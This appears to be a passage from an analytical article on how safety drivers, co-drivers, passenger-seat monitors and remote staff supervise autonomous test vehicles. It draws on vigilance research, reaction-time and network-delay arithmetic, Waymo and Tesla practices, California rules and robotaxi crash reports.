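*Fault injection* means making a system fail on purpose. In AVSC's version, trainees first ride through scripted scenes in which the instructor knows what the automation will do. They then face situations the automation cannot handle, and practise with a degraded system to learn to recognise the signs. All of this takes place on a closed course or in a simulator, and AVSC rules out fault injection on public roads. It also wants refresher courses, because drivers rarely need these skills in ordinary testing.

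The evidence for fault-injection training is indirect. Knowing how the automation would fail helped DeGuzman's participants, but classroom training did not prevent crashes in the Gothenburg experiment. AVSC cites no trial in which fault injection improved professional safety drivers' performance.

Fault injection could also measure how quickly drivers respond and how many faults they miss, because the instructor knows exactly when each fault began. Ruling out a miss probability above 1% takes about 300 errors, which a closed course could supply much faster than road testing. But drivers on a training course expect faults, so the result would be a best case.

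Airports partly solve the same problem by using software to insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*). The equivalent for a safety driver would be a deliberate steering error in ordinary traffic, which AVSC rightly forbids.

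### What a second pair of eyes adds

If two people each independently miss a share $\kappa$ of dangerous errors, both miss a given error with probability $\kappa^2$. Two people who each miss 10% would together miss 1%.

Shared distraction spoils this quickly. Suppose that for a share $q$ of the time something occupies both people, such as a fault message on the screen, and they miss everything. The rest of the time, each misses a share $m$ independently. Then

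$$\kappa = q + (1-q)\,m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa_{\text{both}} = q + (1-q)\,m^2$$

If $\kappa$ is still 10% and $q$ is 5%, then $m$ and $\kappa_{\text{both}}$ are each 5.3%. The pair now misses five times as many errors, although each person is as reliable as before. The arithmetic is the same if nobody is distracted but one error in twenty is of a kind that neither person would recognise in time.

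People may also watch less carefully because they know somebody else is watching. Psychologists call this reduced effort *social loafing*. A related idea, *diffusion of responsibility*, is that each person feels less responsible when others share the task.

| Assumption | Each person misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with full effort | 10% | 1% |
| Something distracts both for 2% of the time | 10% | 2.7% |
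| Something distracts both for 5% of the time | 10% | 5.3% |
| Each relies on the other and misses twice as many | 20% | 4% |
| Each misses 20%, including a shared distraction for 5% of the time | 20% | 7.4% |
| Each relies on the other and catches a quarter fewer | 32.5% | 10.6% |

The last row, where the second person adds nothing, is the one with experimental support. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated process while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected only the team's result to count found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pairs together did no better than individuals.

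In an earlier experiment, reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check the automation's decisions against the raw readings. People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions, while those who believed a partner was checking the same decisions fully checked 85. Over the session, checking rose in the solo group and declined slightly in the group who believed they had a partner.

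Between them, the two members of each pair checked 125 different decisions on average, not significantly more than one person checked alone. Two people working independently, each as hard as a solo participant, would have checked about 137. Loafing therefore seems to have eliminated about half of the expected gain. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the second person. Because the automation never failed, the experiment measured checking but not missed errors.

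Cymek's review also covers two aviation studies in which two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. But when paired participants in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* expected feedback on their own performance, they each did about as well as people working alone, and pairs then had an advantage over individuals. A company could apply this by reviewing the driver's and co-driver's attention separately and telling them beforehand that it will.

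In the chemical-plant experiment, a partition separated the partners and the instructions forbade them to talk, whereas a co-driver in a test car can see that the driver is looking at a phone. AVSC wants a clear division of labour, with the driver responsible for safety and the co-driver helping to monitor the system and the surroundings, though either may speak up about any concern. Separate jobs should reduce loafing, which according to Cymek is stronger when people duplicate each other's work. But they also make the co-driver less likely to notice dangerous errors. If a co-driver with a laptop misses half of these errors and the driver misses 10%, the two together miss 5%, or more if something distracts them both at once.

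A co-driver without controls can only warn the driver, which delays the correction. If the warning takes half a second and the driver responds in 0.83 seconds, the average for California's test drivers, the correction begins about 1.3 seconds after the co-driver notices the error. That would be too late in the lane-drift example, where the driver had 1.1 seconds to correct even the milder steering error.

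The second person therefore probably helps mainly by making the driver better at the job. The driver no longer has to record events and can't use a phone unobserved. No published study seems to have measured either benefit in a test fleet.

### From two people to one

AVSC recommends two people for "early-stage testing", which it defines as demonstrating a prototype in its operational environment, a level on a US defence scale of technological readiness. That could describe almost any test car on a public road. The guide does not specify when this stage ends or how a company should show that one person is enough.

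The earlier formula for uncorrected errors, $U = F \times \kappa$, can be used to estimate how much the software must improve to offset removing the second person. If a pair misses 5.3% of dangerous errors and a lone driver misses 10%, the change nearly doubles the number of uncorrected errors. The software would have to make about half as many dangerous errors to keep the risk the same. If the lone driver also takes over the record-keeping and misses 20%, the software's error rate would have to fall by nearly three-quarters.

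A company is most likely to remove the second person once failures have become rare, which is when AVSC expects drivers to have the most trouble staying vigilant. Before doing so, the company could run one-person and two-person crews on the same routes with the same software and compare how long drivers look away. This wouldn't directly measure how often drivers miss failures, but it would be better than relying on mileage.

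### Cameras that watch the driver

A camera with a live alert can cut short a safety driver's lapse in attention. If a supervisor only checks the recordings the following week, the review may lead to retraining but comes too late to interrupt the lapse.

Based on the glance data from Tempe, an alert triggered by looking away from the road for three seconds would have sounded seven times in the three minutes before the crash. The operator's other 16 downward looks in those minutes were too short to trigger it. The alert might also have interrupted her longest look, on the first lap. Many dangerous errors leave less than three seconds to respond, so such alerts reduce the misses caused by long lapses but do little about brief ones. An alert with a shorter threshold would catch more lapses, but would also sound when the driver checks a mirror or the instruments.

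Nearly all the drivers who crashed in the Gothenburg experiment had their eyes on the road, so such an alert would not have warned them either.

In their Sydney study, Gerling Konrad and colleagues tried to measure whether supervisors looked at the things that mattered. Their software gave full weight to vehicles and pedestrians near the centre of the supervisor's view and half weight to those at the edge. The list of objects came from the car's own sensors and software, so the measure would miss a supervisor's failure to notice a pedestrian the car hadn't detected, even though those are the pedestrians a safety driver most needs to see.

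The researchers ran this analysis after the drives, so it gives no evidence about whether alerts work. They suggest that a live version could warn the driver or reduce what the automation is allowed to do. AVSC wants companies to use only mature monitoring technology, so that they aren't testing the monitor and the car at the same time.

### Waymo's fatigue programme

Waymo has published more detail than most companies about how it keeps its safety drivers alert. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions a fatigue management programme for vehicle operators, and *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) describes a system for preventing, monitoring and mitigating fatigue.

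According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022), Waymo's test drivers learn to recognise tiredness and regularly rate their own alertness in an online survey. Those who report high fatigue may take a break or exercise, and Waymo gives other work to drivers who are too tired to drive that day. The company says it doesn't use the surveys to judge performance, which should make honest answers more likely, but drivers can't report lapses they didn't notice.

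An automated system also watches for signs of fatigue. It can alert the driver with a tone, a vibration under the seat and a flashing light, and send live video to a person elsewhere. A separate alert is for drivers who switch the automation off by accident and don't realise that nobody is driving. The car signals the change to manual control twice, which should shorten the delay before the driver starts steering.

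Waymo concluded from more than ten years of road testing that prevention and monitoring weren't enough, and added small tasks for monotonous stretches of driving. The driver might have to press a button on the steering wheel. Francesca Favaro, who leads Waymo's work on safety research and best practices, told Axios (*Smart cars' biggest safety risk*, 2022) that this checks motor and cognitive skills. A patent application on uspto.report describes a similar method, in which the car gives a voice prompt to press a button, which the driver can do without looking. The thresholds for triggering the task include at least ten minutes and at least ten miles.

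Such a task may help keep a drowsy driver awake, but it is a poor test of whether the driver is watching the road. If the requests come ten minutes apart, a 26.5-second look at a phone has about a 4% chance of overlapping a request, and even then the driver could press the button without looking up.

All the evidence that the programme works comes from Waymo's statements. CleanTechnica's detailed account includes no figures for fatigue, long glances or missed errors before and after the programme began. The good record of Waymo's operators in Phoenix is consistent with an effective programme, but Waymo took other precautions too, so nobody can tell from it how much the fatigue measures contributed. Waymo could find out by varying the tasks or alerts between shifts and comparing the camera data.

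### Test drivers in 2026

Driverless services haven't made the job obsolete. Zoox's safety drivers were still supervising test cars in July 2026, and Waymo starts in each new city with people at the wheel. In August 2026 Waymo announced a service in Munich, its third location outside the United States after London and Japan. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You* reports that people will first drive the cars manually while Waymo maps the streets, and that the service won't take paying passengers until towards the end of 2027. The person is an ordinary driver during the mapping, so the problems of supervision begin only when the automation starts to drive.

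The California DMV's 2026 rules require a test driver to monitor the vehicle's surroundings, how its steering and brakes are responding, and how the automated system is driving. The driver must also be able to take over "immediately" whenever safety requires it. Watching the automation as well as the road is more than the law requires of an ordinary motorist. This legal duty makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't shorten the driver's reaction time.

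According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test for at least 50,000 miles (500,000 for heavy vehicles) with a safety driver, and then for at least the same distance without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. Testing permits last two years before renewal.

Those distances are weak evidence of the safety driver's reliability. If a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, its drivers will face about 50 over the first 50,000 miles. Even if they correct every one, their true probability of missing one could still be almost 6%.

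## Monitors in the passenger seat and remote supervisors

A company that takes the safety driver out of the driver's seat usually keeps people involved in some other way. A monitor may ride in the passenger seat with a control that stops the car, or someone may follow in a second car. Other staff work from an office. A *remote assistant* responds to requests from the driving software, which stays in control. A *remote driver* steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link.

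| Role | What the person can do | Can they stop a dangerous action within a second or two? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the passenger seat | Press a stop control | Yes, if they are watching and the control brakes hard |
| Person in a following car | Watch from behind, and stop the car by radio if it has such a control | Rarely, because the test car blocks much of the view ahead |
| Remote assistant | Answer a question or suggest a path | No |
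| Remote driver | Drive over a data link | Only if they are already connected and watching |

A stop control is less effective than a steering wheel, even for someone sitting in the car. In the lane-drift example, the car was travelling at 50 km/h and the milder steering error would take it over the line after 18 metres. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 12 metres to stop. If the wheels stay turned while it brakes, the monitor has to trigger the stop within the first 6 metres, or 0.4 seconds, whereas a driver who could steer had 1.1 seconds to react. If the monitor took 0.83 seconds, the average reaction time that California's test drivers reported, the car would still cross the line at about 34 km/h.

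If a pedestrian is straight ahead, a stop control could work about as well as a brake pedal, provided it brakes at full force. A control that signals the car to pull over is much less effective, because the software that made the mistake still controls how the car stops.

### Adding up the remote delay

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven American developers how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice, and that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request. Tesla was the only company to say that its remote staff sometimes drive the vehicles.

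*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published that March by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists the companies' delays. Typical one-way delays between car and office ranged from 80 to 300 milliseconds. Motional's data took 300 milliseconds to reach the office and replies took 80, presumably because video contains much more data than a reply. Worst-case delays were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Tesla gave no figure, although delay matters most for a company whose staff drive the cars remotely.

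The network is only part of the delay before a remote driver's command takes effect:

$$\tau_{\text{remote}} = t_{\text{camera}} + t_{\text{to office}} + t_{\text{display}} + t_{\text{human}} + t_{\text{to car}}$$

The camera captures and compresses each image, and the office equipment unpacks and displays it. Then the person responds, and the command travels back.

| Stage | Good link, fast response | Poor link, slow response |
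|---|---|---|
| Camera and encoding | 0.05 s | 0.10 s |
| Network to the office | 0.15 s | 0.50 s |
| Decoding and display | 0.05 s | 0.10 s |
| Human response | 0.83 s | 2.72 s |
| Command's return | 0.15 s | 0.50 s |
| **Total** | **1.23 s** | **3.92 s** |
| Distance travelled at 30 mph | 16 m | 53 m |
| Distance travelled at 45 mph | 25 m | 79 m |

The first column uses Waymo's median delay for its American staff and the reaction time from California. The second uses May Mobility's worst case in both directions and the average from the takeover experiments. The camera and display times are assumptions, and the companies' network figures may already include part of them.

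The equipment and network add 0.4 seconds on the good link, or 8 metres at 45 mph, and 1.2 seconds on the poor link, or 24 metres. Even the shorter delay makes the remote driver too late to correct the milder steering error, which a driver in the seat could have corrected just in time.

Delay also makes ordinary steering harder. A remote driver sees where the car was a moment ago, and the car moves further before the driver's command reaches it. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car doing 45 mph covers 6 metres in that time.

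These totals assume that the person is already watching the right car, which a remote assistant normally isn't. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the average time between a car's request and the answer is "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, a car that kept moving would travel 67 metres at 30 mph, or 101 metres at 45 mph, before it received any advice. Accordingly, Waymo does not use its assistants to avoid collisions.

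### Lost connections and borrowed eyes

If the connection fails, a stop command can't reach the car, so the car has to be able to stop safely by itself. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection. Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can reach safety without guidance. Relying on the software when the link to remote staff fails is an important change from the old arrangement, in which a safety driver was the backup for the software.

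A lost link is harder to handle while a remote person is steering the car. Tesla's letter lists several precautions. Remote staff can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. The system also checks the connection before it accepts commands. At 10 mph, the car travels 5.5 metres during the 1.23-second delay of a good link, and firm braking then stops it in little more than a metre. The low speed makes a serious injury much less likely, but the car could still hit a fence less than 5 metres away.

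A remote supervisor also has less information than someone in the car. Motional's staff see only what the exterior cameras and sensors provide. They can't feel the car tilt as it leaves the road, and they can't see a low object outside the picture. Zoox shows its staff what the car detects and what it plans to do, which should help them anticipate its actions. But a pedestrian the software has missed may also be missing from the display of detections.

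A person responsible for several cars can give each one even less attention. By the earlier formula for glances, a supervisor who cycles through ten video feeds every ten seconds would miss about nine in ten errors that leave one second to respond, even with no network delay.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for roughly every 43. Nobody could supervise that many moving cars at once. The assistants instead wait in a pool and answer the cars' requests one at a time. This largely avoids the vigilance problem, because the car alerts a person instead of relying on them to notice something. But a car that doesn't detect its own failure sends no request, so the assistants aren't alerted.

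Waymo's cars could need help often even though the company has few remote staff. Having 70 people on duty around the clock provides 11,760 working hours a week. If each session took 30 seconds, that would be enough for 1.4 million sessions, or about one for every three miles Waymo's cars drive. The actual number of sessions must be lower, because staff need time between requests, but Waymo treats it as a trade secret. None of the seven companies told Markey how often remote staff help.

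Requests can also arrive at the same time, for instance when a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a district. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can bring in more people or take robotaxis out of service. Both measures shorten the queue, but a car still waits more than a second for an answer.

### Tesla moves the supervisor

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) describes a fleet of about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat. Tesla's letter to Markey calls the service "fully autonomous" from June 2025 on and doesn't mention the observers.

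Accounts differ on where these safety monitors sat during two crashes in Austin. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places them behind the wheel, while *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* places them in the passenger seat. The passenger seat fits the events better, because in both cases the car was stuck or needed directions and the monitor asked a remote operator for help. Someone behind the wheel could have driven it themselves. Tesla's letter lists what its remote staff can do, from unlocking the doors to nudging the car forwards, but not which controls the monitors had, so it is hard to know whether a monitor could have braked as fast as a safety driver.

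Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter that tallies the federal crash reports. The service reached Dallas and Houston in April. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) cites tracking data that put about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. Electrek adds that, as of July, Tesla had not used higher-speed routes without someone in the car. So the company removed the monitors first where a mistake was likely to do less damage. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to compare crashes before and after the removal.

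### The crash record with and without monitors

Tesla's federal reports list 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, by Motorhead's count. A monitor was aboard in 19 of them and absent in the other 24. The crashes without a monitor began in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

| Period | Crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
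| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | nearly 2 million | about 83,000 |

The first row comes from Fortune (2026) and the second from Motorhead's figures. The cars seem to have done better once the monitors had gone, but a gap of this size could easily be chance, the mileage is only an estimate, and the software changed between the two periods. Monthly mileage would show whether the increase in August came from a larger fleet or a worse crash rate, but Motorhead gives only the total.

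Fortune also compares the 57,000 miles with Tesla's estimate that an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Like other fleet comparisons, this one probably makes human drivers look safer than they are, because people don't report every minor collision. The robotaxi crashes in Fortune's earlier report include a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph and another that backed into a fixed object at 2 mph. Tesla published its crash descriptions in full in May 2026, after redacting them for a year. They showed that inattentive human drivers had caused most of the collisions by hitting the robotaxi from behind or the side.

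Other events left time for a monitor to act. In August 2026 a passenger filmed a driverless Tesla in Austin as it crept towards a row of plastic posts, backed up, crept forwards again and then drove through them. The car carried on driving, according to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*. A monitor with a stop button would have had several seconds to press it. But monitors did not always prevent collisions. In September 2025, when Tesla still used monitors, a car in Austin turned into a car park entrance and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Another did the same in Dallas eight months later, at 5 mph.

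In September 2026, a driverless car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone. One of the two riders reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A safety driver might have seen the pothole and slowed down, but a remote assistant would have learned about it only if the car had sent a request for help.

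### Crashes with a remote driver in control

A remote driver was in control in five of the 43 crashes. Electrek describes the first three.

- In Austin in July 2025, a car would not move forward. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, and took it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor aboard had minor injuries.
- In Austin in January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
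- In Houston in May 2026, a car needed help to leave a dead-end street. It went onto a grassy slope, and the remote driver hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

Delay alone is unlikely to explain these crashes. At 2 mph, a car travels only 1.1 metres during a 1.23-second delay, and Tesla described the stump as hidden, so a faster connection might have made no difference. A poor view seems at least as likely a cause. The two Austin crashes also show that a monitor may add little once someone else is driving. The monitor had just handed the problem to a colleague who was supposed to solve it, which is a natural moment to stop supervising, and at 8 mph a car covers 3.6 metres a second.

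Electrek points out that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. Successful interventions don't produce crash reports, so this would be true of even the best remote drivers. Unless we know how many interventions succeeded, five crashes could mean that remote driving fails one time in ten or one time in ten thousand.

The reports are also easy to misread. Tesla listed its system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, although a person was driving, according to the descriptions. For two of them, it omitted the remote operator from the driver-type field. Anyone who sorted crashes by that field, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did with earlier data, would misclassify those two.

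### Waymo's advisers

Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road. Its assistants may check whether a passenger has left something behind or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software can reject the suggestion. Most of the time, the software resolves the problem before the assistant responds. In more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, Motorhead found none in which a remote operator was driving.

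Waymo does have one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forwards at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training. Moving a stranded car at 2 mph may well be safer than leaving it in traffic, so Waymo differs from Tesla in how much freedom it gives the remote person, as well as on the principle of remote driving.

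About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where the median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds instead of 150. Markey's office treats the distance as a safety risk. An extra tenth of a second in each direction would matter for a remote driver, but it makes little difference to someone who takes several seconds to read and answer a question. The office's other concern, that these staff hold Philippine rather than American driving licences, seems more relevant to the quality of the answers.

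Bad advice from a remote assistant can be dangerous even if the assistant never controls the car. Markey's office describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's software did not in this case, perhaps because the assistant was helping with exactly what the software could not determine itself. Software can reject advice that conflicts with what it detects, such as a path through a cyclist, but this offers less protection when the software cannot reliably interpret the scene and the human is wrong.

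### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. California's April 2026 rules set licence, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. The California DMV took its definitions of the two jobs from SAE International's taxonomy, after companies complained that its draft didn't match how the industry divides them.

The rules also require a two-way voice link on which the company must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials declare an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it, according to the California DMV. Those limits suit a car that is blocking a fire engine but are far too long for one about to hit someone, which the rules don't rely on remote staff to prevent.

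The Chinese transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 call for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis, about 14 times as many people per car as Waymo has on duty. This should shorten queues for help and make it more likely that someone notices a car behaving oddly. But by the same formula as before, a person who looks at three feeds in turn, for one second each, would still miss about two in three errors that leave one second to respond.

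Remote staff mostly help cars that are stuck or moving very slowly, rather than respond to emergencies. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote sessions helped a car get past an unusual stationary obstacle. That share has since fallen to about 6%, as the software got better at changing lanes and going around things. The remaining requests still usually come from cars that have stopped or are moving very slowly, for example because of odd traffic controls at a pick-up point. Four of Tesla's five remote-driving crashes likewise began with a car that had stopped or couldn't proceed. A commercial service needs remote staff to get stuck cars moving again, but a sudden swerve or a failure to notice a pedestrian has to be prevented in less time than a message takes to reach the office and return. When nobody is in the car, the driving software and whatever automatic checks the engineers have built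 beneath it have to do this.
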